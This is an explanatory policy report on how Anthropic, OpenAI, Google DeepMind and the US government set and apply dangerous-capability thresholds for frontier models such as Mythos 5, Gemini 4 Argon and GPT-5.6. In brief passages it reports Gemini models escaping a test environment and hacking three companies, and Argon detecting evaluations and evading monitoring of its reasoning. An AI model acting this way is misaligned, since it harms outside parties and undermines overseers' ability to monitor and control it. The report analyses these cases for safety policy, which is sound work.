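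In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get help with a dangerous project and then judge how useful the model was. In the tests of Mythos 5, several reviewers said that it gave help with design that "few people could provide on demand", within the limits of published knowledge. But experts know which questions to ask and can recognise and correct bad advice, so a model may seem more useful to them than it would be to a novice. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how far the same people would have got without the model.

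The thresholds describe uplift, which can be measured in a controlled trial. Researchers randomly give some participants a model and others only ordinary tools, and the uplift is the difference in their results. These trials are slow, so the models are often out of date when the results appear. Participants also have to work on harmless substitutes for the dangerous task, and they lack the motivation and time of a real attacker.

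### A trial with 153 novices

In a trial of this kind published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

Those percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, a difference of one person. Because so few people succeeded, a standard 95% interval for the effect on the completion rate ranges from a fall of more than three-quarters to almost tripling. The study would have needed about 630 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

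The results for individual tasks were more favourable to the models. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though their interval was wide and included no uplift at all. Small gains can add up over a project. If someone had to complete three independent tasks in a row, a 1.4-fold gain on each would multiply the chance of finishing by about 2.7:

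1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2.7

The trial did not find such an effect, but it was too small to rule it out. Its strongest finding is that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since about 95% of participants with access to the models still failed to finish.

The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. Mythos 5 came out about a year after the models in the trial and is far more capable, and people have had more practice working with AI. The trial included no experts, so it has almost no bearing on CB-2. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model.

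In its August report, Anthropic cites a 1.42-fold uplift from a study of 2025 models, apparently this one. Mowshowitz was not very worried by an uplift of that size. He was more concerned about acceleration of ten times or more, and most concerned about models that let people do things they otherwise could not.

### Mythos 5: significant help but not CB-2

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is hard to reconcile with that judgment.

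The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 came from an exercise in which two-person teams used the model to plan a biology project on paper. Three teams were specialists in the subject and three were general biologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the system card.

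Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The teams did it in 16 hours. With eight-hour days, that is a large saving:

72.5 × 8 = 580 hours, and 580 ÷ 16 ≈ 36

If the graders had a single person in mind, the saving in labour was about 18-fold, because each team had two members.

The exercise has serious weaknesses as evidence. No team worked without the model, so the figure of 72.5 days is an estimate, and nobody knows whether the specialists would have won unaided. With only six teams, general biologists would take the top two places by chance one time in five even if the two groups were equally good. A plan that graders rate highly may also still fail in a laboratory.

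Anthropic reasoned that a model can be very useful to a weapons team without replacing the specialist the team lacks, and pointed to Mythos 5's weak ideas and poor strategic judgement. These weaknesses are relevant because a leading specialist is valuable largely for knowing which of many plausible ideas will work. A team that could not tell good advice from bad might just use the model to pursue a bad plan faster.

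But CB-2 is about what a team can do with the model, and Anthropic's definition includes recent PhDs from leading programmes in that team, who could supply some of the judgement the model lacks. Mowshowitz concluded that Mythos 5 had probably crossed "the real CB-2", meaning the danger the threshold was written to identify.

Anthropic's finding is defensible under the current definition and doubtful under the previous one. The company changed the definition two weeks before releasing Mythos 5. There is no direct evidence that it did so to avoid a finding against the model, but changing a definition just before a close decision makes the decision less credible. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by publishing its judgement under both definitions.

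Anthropic also treated uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. It was not sure whether Mythos 5 had reached either one, but it acted as if the model had reached CB-1 and concluded that it had not reached CB-2. *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, from gentic.news, argues that rules like the one applied at CB-2 are biased towards "not crossed", because gaps in the evidence count in the model's favour.

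The finding made less practical difference than it might have, because Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon, and Fable 5's wider biology and chemistry classifiers already did much of what the company plans for CB-2. A finding that the model had crossed the threshold would have had more effect on security against theft and on what Anthropic had to explain publicly.

### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

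In September, Anthropic likewise treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It was also somewhat uncertain whether the 5.1 models had reached CB-2.

In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a description of another exercise, in which participants had 16 hours to work on problems involving rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report had so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

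Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would otherwise have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Both figures are far below the 72.5 days for Mythos 5 in June, although Mythos 5.2 is the stronger model. The tasks or the grading must have differed, so these numbers can't show a trend from June to November.

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 but asked what higher score would have led the company to decide otherwise. This is a good question because the policy doesn't specify a required score.

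### OpenAI's precaution with ChatGPT agent

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that in its tests so far, even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not pose severe risks in areas such as biology. Three months later it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, and put the corresponding safeguards in place before release.

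OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and the company said it had no definitive evidence that this model could. To settle the question, OpenAI would have needed a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which appeared seven months after the launch and still left a wide range of possible effects.

With hindsight, OpenAI may have acted early. The trial used models from about the same period and found no increase in how many novices finished. However, practical laboratory work is only part of what a novice would need help with, and the trial could not rule out a substantial effect even there. OpenAI's decision was reasonable given what it knew in July 2025.

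### Designating a model because danger cannot be excluded

A precautionary designation mainly reflects the limits of the evidence about a model's abilities. OpenAI's High rating of ChatGPT agent meant that the company could not establish that the model was below that threshold, and it was not proof that ChatGPT could help make a weapon. Precautionary designations also depart from the plan behind the early frameworks, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the developer adds stricter safeguards. Under a precautionary rule, the developer adds them before it knows whether the model has exceeded that level.

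The best argument for acting before there is proof is the same as for strict classifiers. A developer can lift an unnecessary restriction within days, but nobody can undo the release of a pathogen. The most relevant tests also take longer than the interval between models, so if a developer waited for proof, the model would usually be on sale before it decided.

How much precaution this justifies depends on the size of the risk, about which very little is known. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August Risk Report, Anthropic gave each threat actor a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to develop a novel weapon and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success. It put the chance that someone would then use the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Its high estimate of the total risk was 1 in 50 per decade, and it cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. The totals fit these ranges if there are about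 ten such actors:

- Low estimate: 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000
- High estimate: 10 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 1 in 50

The high estimate, 1 in 50, is 400 times the low one, 1 in 20,000. If the high estimate is right, a safeguard that removed even a tenth of the risk would be worth a great deal of inconvenience, but the case for restricting a whole field of research is much weaker if the low one is right. Mowshowitz thought several of the inputs were too low and objected that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI gives.

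Evidence of actual misuse is also inconclusive. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers notable cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them in biology. Only one, a case of distillation, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. But Fable had been publicly available for less than three months by the end of that period, and the company could report only what it had detected.

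Most of the burden of precaution falls on legitimate researchers, because dangerous and useful biology often begin with the same questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked questions about such toxins would also obstruct work on such medicines. If it allowed them all, a skilled attacker could pass off a weapons project as drug research.

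In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Fable 5.2 reduced the blocks further in November, but Help Net Security reports that the model's classifiers still block most biology research tasks. The August cut therefore probably helped students and people with everyday questions more than working biologists.

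When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Opus 5 now answers instead, and its answers are better than those Opus 4.8 gave in June. Researchers who need the full model still depend on the life sciences scheme for Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the scheme as open to organisations, which suits universities and drug companies better than researchers who work alone.

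Applying a rating as a precaution also makes it less informative. Once a developer applies High or CB-1 to every strong model, the label no longer distinguishes models that tests have shown to be dangerous from those whose danger hasn't been ruled out. The article on gentic.news proposes intermediate warning levels that would require some safeguards on partial evidence. A developer could then take precautions without implying that a model had reached the full threshold, and could reserve the heaviest restrictions for models with stronger evidence of danger.

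## Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind already uses a warning level much like the one gentic.news proposes. Its safety framework includes an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model could do severe harm, so that the company can prepare before a model reaches that level.

Google DeepMind first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, appears to be in force. Google's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model uses a type of threshold that this version introduced.

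### What counts as a Critical Capability Level

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. A CCL is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Google sets each CCL by identifying the main ways a model could lead to such harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

The framework has a CCL for each of these two kinds of misuse:

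- **Cyber uplift level 1.** The model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".
- **CBRN uplift level 1.** CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", again with additional expected harm at severe scale.

An exploratory CCL covers models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and two others cover models that speed up or automate AI research.

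Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 1% to 2%:

(0.02 − 0.01) × 100,000 = 1,000 additional expected deaths a year

It is unclear whether that would reach the CCL, because Google doesn't say how much harm counts as "severe". OpenAI's framework does give a rough scale.

In April, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover significant but not severe harm. There is a TCL for CBRN but none for cyber. A model reaches the TCL for stealth and situational awareness if it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

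### How the alert threshold works

The alert threshold is part of a longer process:

1. Google assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. It assesses a later version again if the version's abilities have improved enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.
2. The main part of this assessment is a set of early warning evaluations, which test the model against specific threats. Google gives the model suitable tools and computing power, since attackers may do the same.
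3. Google compares the evidence with the alert threshold. This evidence can include expert judgement as well as test scores.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL, involving internal and external experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards.

The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL is meant to cover the progress that models could make before the next assessment. In an invented example, a score of 80 on a cyber test corresponds to the CCL, and models gain up to 10 points between assessments. Google would then set the alert at 70 or lower:

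80 − 10 = 70

If models began to gain 15 points between assessments, Google would have to lower the alert to 65 or test more often, and the framework allows both. But Google defines its CCLs by harm in the world rather than by a test score, so in practice the size of the margin is a matter of judgement.

Google can also change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the CCL. The framework doesn't define "distant". Changing the threshold makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets Google respond to a warning by moving the threshold that triggered it.

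### What a CCL requires, and who decides

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google must investigate and plan. If the model reaches a misuse CCL, Google must also produce a safety case, an argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which colleagues or outsiders could assess. Google can't release the model externally until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

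The framework doesn't identify this body or specify who decides whether a model has reached a CCL. Anthropic and OpenAI both name the people or groups responsible for comparable decisions. Google's one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. In its critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk called the section thin and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. It still considered version 3.1 an improvement overall, mainly because of the TCLs and stricter security.

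Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach a CCL even if competitors already sell something just as dangerous. But when Google decides whether to release the model, it may conclude that the release adds little risk if competitors' models are as capable and have weaker safeguards. That may be true of a single release, but it allows the kind of excuse that Anthropic ruled out in 2023 when it left rival models out of its comparisons.

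The safeguards for a misuse CCL apply only to external releases, whereas OpenAI's Critical level requires misuse safeguards during development. Google does recommend protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft as soon as the model reaches a CCL. The recommended standard, Security Level 2+, starts from the second of RAND's five levels and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google recognises that states might want to steal a model with strong cyber abilities, but argues that tighter security isn't worth the lost innovation, partly because defenders can use AI too.

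A model can also do damage before anyone releases it. In September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Google's cyber CCL concerns people who misuse a model, so it isn't designed for such incidents. The framework's TCL for stealth and situational awareness covers harmful conduct by the model itself, as well as risky internal uses.

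### Findings from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Google has found that several of its models reached the cyber alert threshold, but the findings below don't include any model reaching the cyber CCL.

| Model | Date of assessment | Finding on cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
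| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Google "cannot rule out" that the model is approaching the CCL |

The first two findings come from the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas. They mean Google thought a model might reach the CCL before its next assessment, not that either model could already cause severe harm.

The alert seems to have worked fairly well as a warning. Gemini 3 Pro set it off about 11 months before Google reported that Argon might be close to the CCL. Gemini 3.1 Pro also set it off during that period, but the alert alone could not show how close that model was to the CCL.

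Argon's result is harder to classify. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes a passage from the safety report in which Google describes "a significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models. Google then says it can't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching three thresholds: the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

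Read literally, this wording is hardly stronger than an alert, which already means that a model may be getting close to a CCL. But Google also says that it added safeguards in response to the new capabilities, and that the cyber result indicates potential for significant uplift. Google was probably taking a precaution, as OpenAI did when it treated Astra as possibly Critical before confirming the rating. Mowshowitz took the finding to mean that Argon had potentially crossed key thresholds, which goes further than Google's wording. Google would have been clearer if it had labeled each CCL "reached", "not reached" or "treated as reached".

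The wording is even less informative for stealth, because a model reaches that TCL when Google merely can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google is saying that it can't rule out that Argon is nearing that level.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

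Mowshowitz reports that Argon detects when it is being tested much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and he found mixed evidence on whether this changed its results. He also reports that Argon can often evade monitoring of its written reasoning when it has an incentive to, although it then performs worse on hard tasks. Good behaviour and low scores are therefore less reassuring, as they are for Astra.

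### Why Argon began with restricted access

Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). For about two weeks, Google limited outside access to members of its Fairwind Program, which serves governments, cybersecurity partners and selected cloud customers. Google released Argon worldwide to paying developers and businesses, and to Pro and Ultra subscribers, on 13 October, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

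The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* quotes Google's two reasons for the delay, neither of which refers to a CCL. Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release, and that it wanted feedback from early testers while it improved Argon's guardrails.

The framework permits the two-week restriction but doesn't require it. It treats a small private release as less risky than a public one, and Google may skip the full capability assessment for a few trusted testers if the governance function accepts the risk. Google's work on the guardrails overlaps with the framework, since a model that has reached a CCL needs adequate safeguards before its public release. Most likely, Google chose the restriction for practical and political reasons, and the framework affected that choice only through the safeguards.

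At the general release, Google added three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks, as Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes:

- One layer analyses the request and the conversation around it.
- Another uses components inside the model to detect dangerous requests that look harmless.
- The last monitors the model's reasoning and can interrupt the conversation.

In Google's internal evaluations, the public version refused to write exploit code or help make biological weapons.

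Kavukcuoglu said that Google would release Argon to trusted defenders and its own teams "without cyber guardrails", according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. The lasting restriction therefore applies to the unguarded version of Argon. Anthropic makes a similar division between Fable and Mythos, but Google uses the same name for both versions.

### Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and the Fairwind terms

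Google also offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a separate model for cybersecurity work. Google at first offered its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, only to governments and trusted partners, who used it through CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing flaws in code. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google published no criteria for choosing those partners.

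The framework does not require a separate cyber model or a restricted list of users for one. Google can impose stricter controls than the framework requires, and it probably did so here because a model built to find and test vulnerabilities is useful to attackers whether or not it reaches a CCL. There is no public finding on whether Flash Cyber reaches one. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has an entry for Gemini 3.8 Flash but no separate one for Flash Cyber.

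Fairwind is Google's programme for giving defenders its most advanced cyber capabilities, so its terms probably apply to 3.8 Flash Cyber as well as to the unguarded version of Argon. Under the terms on Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page, partners can use the models only for defence and research, which can include dual-use tasks such as authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis. Each user must sign in individually with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, and the organisation must apply access controls. Google also does due diligence on participants.

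Members of the public need a paid plan to use Argon, but they don't have to join Fairwind. They get the version with guardrails, so an independent security researcher can use Argon for ordinary coding, but it may refuse to write an exploit that a Fairwind partner could obtain.

### Late reports and missing detail

Google has faced criticism for releasing models before publishing its safety findings. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to disclose its models' capabilities and the results of its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available without a model card. Google answered that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had first said this a week earlier.

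Google has been quicker since then. It published a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the same month as the model card. Argon's model card is dated 13 October 2026, the day of the general release and about two weeks after the first outside users, the Fairwind partners, began using the model. The framework sets no deadline for publishing an assessment. Under the framework, Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

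Argon's safety report is 217 pages long, and its model card is 14. Google said it had expanded its reporting because capabilities were advancing quickly and managing the risks required "greater transparency and accountability to the public". Mowshowitz welcomed the length but found the report frustrating. He thought it gave many scores without enough context to interpret them and had a confusing table of thresholds. He also accused Google of choosing which of two older models, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare with Argon so that Argon would always come out ahead. Google kept its description of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets.

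The criticism about context matters most for the CCLs. As with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2, readers don't know what score would have changed the outcome. Google acknowledges in the framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. This is a fair reason not to reduce a CCL to a single number, but Google could still state in advance what evidence would persuade it that a model had reached that level.

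## The United States government's covered frontier models

One reason Google gave for delaying Argon's general release was a voluntary US government process for access to new models. That process appears to be the one that President Donald Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order created a class called the "covered frontier model", based on a model's ability in cyberattack and defence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google classify their own models, but the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models belong to this class. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

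### A classified test and an unpublished threshold

Section 3 of the order gave the job of setting up the process to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

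The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The order gives none of them a veto.

The order is slightly unclear about what the director determines. It first tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then says the director makes "such a determination", which could mean the threshold or the status of a particular model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads it as the status of a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that one official would then write the standard and apply it with no outside check. OpenAI's leadership has the same double role under the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI at least publishes its definitions.

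The order has no rule for ambiguous test results and no procedure for removing a model from the class. Developers see the government's assessments only "as appropriate".

The Commerce Department helps design the process but is not among those the director must consult about the determination. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a *Washington Post* report that Commerce and the spy agencies disagreed over who should evaluate models. Commerce already had agreements giving it access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had published some of its findings. Soon after Trump signed the order, reports emerged that the administration had told the centre to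 stop publishing, which prompted a letter of inquiry from Senator Budd's office (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). If those reports are right, the government's civilian testing became less open in the same month that the NSA took over the designation.

### The steps a developer can take

The order also called for a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered frontier model.
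2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under terms that protect the developer's secrets and limit how the government uses the model.
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, not from public release as press reports often say. A developer that wants to give partners a model on 1 October would give the government access on 1 September at the earliest, and would have to ask about the model's status before then. The order sets no deadline for the government's answer. It also doesn't limit how long only partners can use the model, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The 30-day period was reportedly 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Wilson Sonsini.

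Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. A developer can therefore decline all three steps without violating the order.

A developer can't decline the designation itself. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said that the NSA "makes that call through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. His description matches the text, but the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model if its developer refused to hand it over. An unwanted designation is more likely for a model already on sale, which the NSA could use like any other customer.

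Under the order, the designation creates no duties for a developer that stays out of the framework. To spread covered models among defenders, Section 2 directs CISA to help government agencies and critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to them where appropriate.

### What the designation leaves out

The "covered frontier model" designation depends only on a model's cyber capabilities. A model that could replace a leading weapons biologist, and so reach Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, would not qualify if it were mediocre at hacking. The order also has no test for a model's own harmful conduct, although a model that attacks systems without permission would need many of the abilities that the NSA presumably measures.

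The order gives no public figure for training compute or benchmark scores, and it doesn't describe the abilities that would count as "advanced". The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". The agencies have not published a definition since.

People familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would cover top-tier products from US developers and exempt cheaper ones, according to Semafor. If the vetting is limited to US developers, it would miss a foreign model of similar ability that American attackers could use. The Congressional Research Service identified other possible gaps: developers might decline to take part, the agencies might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

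### GPT-5.6 and the first restricted release

The administration began restricting releases before the framework existed. In late June, the offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

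OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it gave only about 20 companies access to the three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. The restriction covered even Luna, the cheapest version, which is hard to reconcile with the later report that the government would exempt cheaper models.

A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. In tests on two browsers, however, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below Critical, the top level of the company's scale. The administration was willing to restrict the model well before it reached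 that level, and the classified threshold may be similarly low.

OpenAI and the press described the government's role differently. OpenAI said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to confirm the press account when he said that extensive testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers", as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

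Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the restricted phase lasted two weeks. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month before that, so officials were involved for roughly six weeks before the general release.

Government approval of partners then extended beyond this one launch. In July, CNBC reported that the government was deciding who could join Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. By August, about 100 organisations had access, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The order describes developers and the government selecting partners together, so a government veto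 over the list would go beyond its text.

### A finished framework that nobody has published

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also refused to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

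The NSA soon made clear that it wanted broad access. On 27 August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director would not identify the participating companies. Defense One (2026) later named the deputy director as Tim Kosiba and said the NSA was engaging heavily with frontier developers.

The clearest known case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September after rating it Critical in cybersecurity. Altman said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He did not disclose the result. Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish results or confirm that a review took place.

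Astra would be a natural candidate for the designation because the administration had already restricted GPT-5.6 Sol, a much weaker model. But no public statement shows that the NSA's director designated Astra. The submission alone doesn't establish this, because asking whether a model qualifies is a voluntary step in the framework.

The Federation of American Scientists noted on 9 October that the term "covered frontier model" still had no public definition. Four days later, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

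As of early December 2026, the White House does not appear to have released the framework, and neither the government nor any developer appears to have publicly named a covered frontier model. Several may exist, but secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether any do.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies agreed to a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". It covers the controls companies apply to themselves, rather than the government tests covered by Executive Order 14409.

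The administration met the signatories on 3 December to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. The reported commitments don't mention covered frontier models or the NSA's benchmark. An external auditor could give outsiders some assurance about a company's controls, but would not tell them whether its model had crossed the classified threshold.

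On 4 October, Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they would be due around 1 February 2027. The force is considering mandatory incident reports, and its remit includes standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its recommendations could therefore lead to changes in the designation, but there is no public evidence that the force or the Accord has changed the process so far.

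### Whether the threshold should be public

De Mooy accepts that the government has good reason to review dangerous models before release, but objects that developers can't tell in advance whether a review will apply to them. US export rules have long dealt with a similar problem by publishing thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while keeping the government's assessment methods classified. A company can then work out its obligations without seeing classified information.

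She proposes questions that any fair process should answer. The order answers few of them:

| Question | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Advanced cyber capability above a classified threshold |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days of access before release to partners, with nothing on extensions |
| Who chooses the partners? | The developer and the government together, with no criteria |
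| How can a developer contest a decision? | No procedure |
| What does the public learn? | No duty to publish anything |

The export comparison is imperfect because engineers can't read a model's hacking ability from its specifications the way they can read the length of a key from a design document. A published score would mean little without the test behind it, but developers could train their models on a published test. This is a real risk, since OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of ExploitBench's flaws during training.

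A government can describe a threshold in words without releasing the test for it. OpenAI does this for its Critical level, and the NSA could publish something similar. De Mooy also suggests a public screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers would know when to expect a review. The classified test would then determine the outcome.

A Semafor columnist made the most developed defence of secrecy, arguing that the government isn't hiding much because there "isn't a ball to hide yet". The columnist compared AI testing to aviation safety in the 1920s and said nobody can yet certify a model as safe. On this view, the framework is mainly valuable because it gives the government early notice of new cyber capabilities for both attack and defence, which it has good reason to keep private.

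This is a good argument for classifying specific findings. If the NSA learns that a model can break into a certain kind of router, publishing the flaw before anyone has fixed it would help attackers. But it's a weak argument for hiding a review's length or existence. Because the science is immature, errors are more likely, which makes outside checks more useful. If the process exists largely to give the government a head start, the public shouldn't treat a completed review as evidence that a model is safe.

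The government examines these models and is also a customer for them. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA thus has its own reasons to want early access, regardless of the risk a model poses to the public. The order allows limits on how the government uses a model under review, but the terms containing any such limits are not public.

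As a middle course, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that government-sponsored research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money. The federation also wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for trusted partners. The plan would add an independent check without exposing test results, but it would add time to a review that has only 30 days. The published criteria would be much easier to adopt than the outside assessments, because describing which hospitals or banks may apply reveals nothing about a model.

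### How voluntary the review is

The law supports the administration's description of the process as voluntary. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress", according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. De Mooy agrees that an executive order can't force a company to hand over its model without power that Congress has already granted. One possible source of that power is the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to demand information from AI developers.

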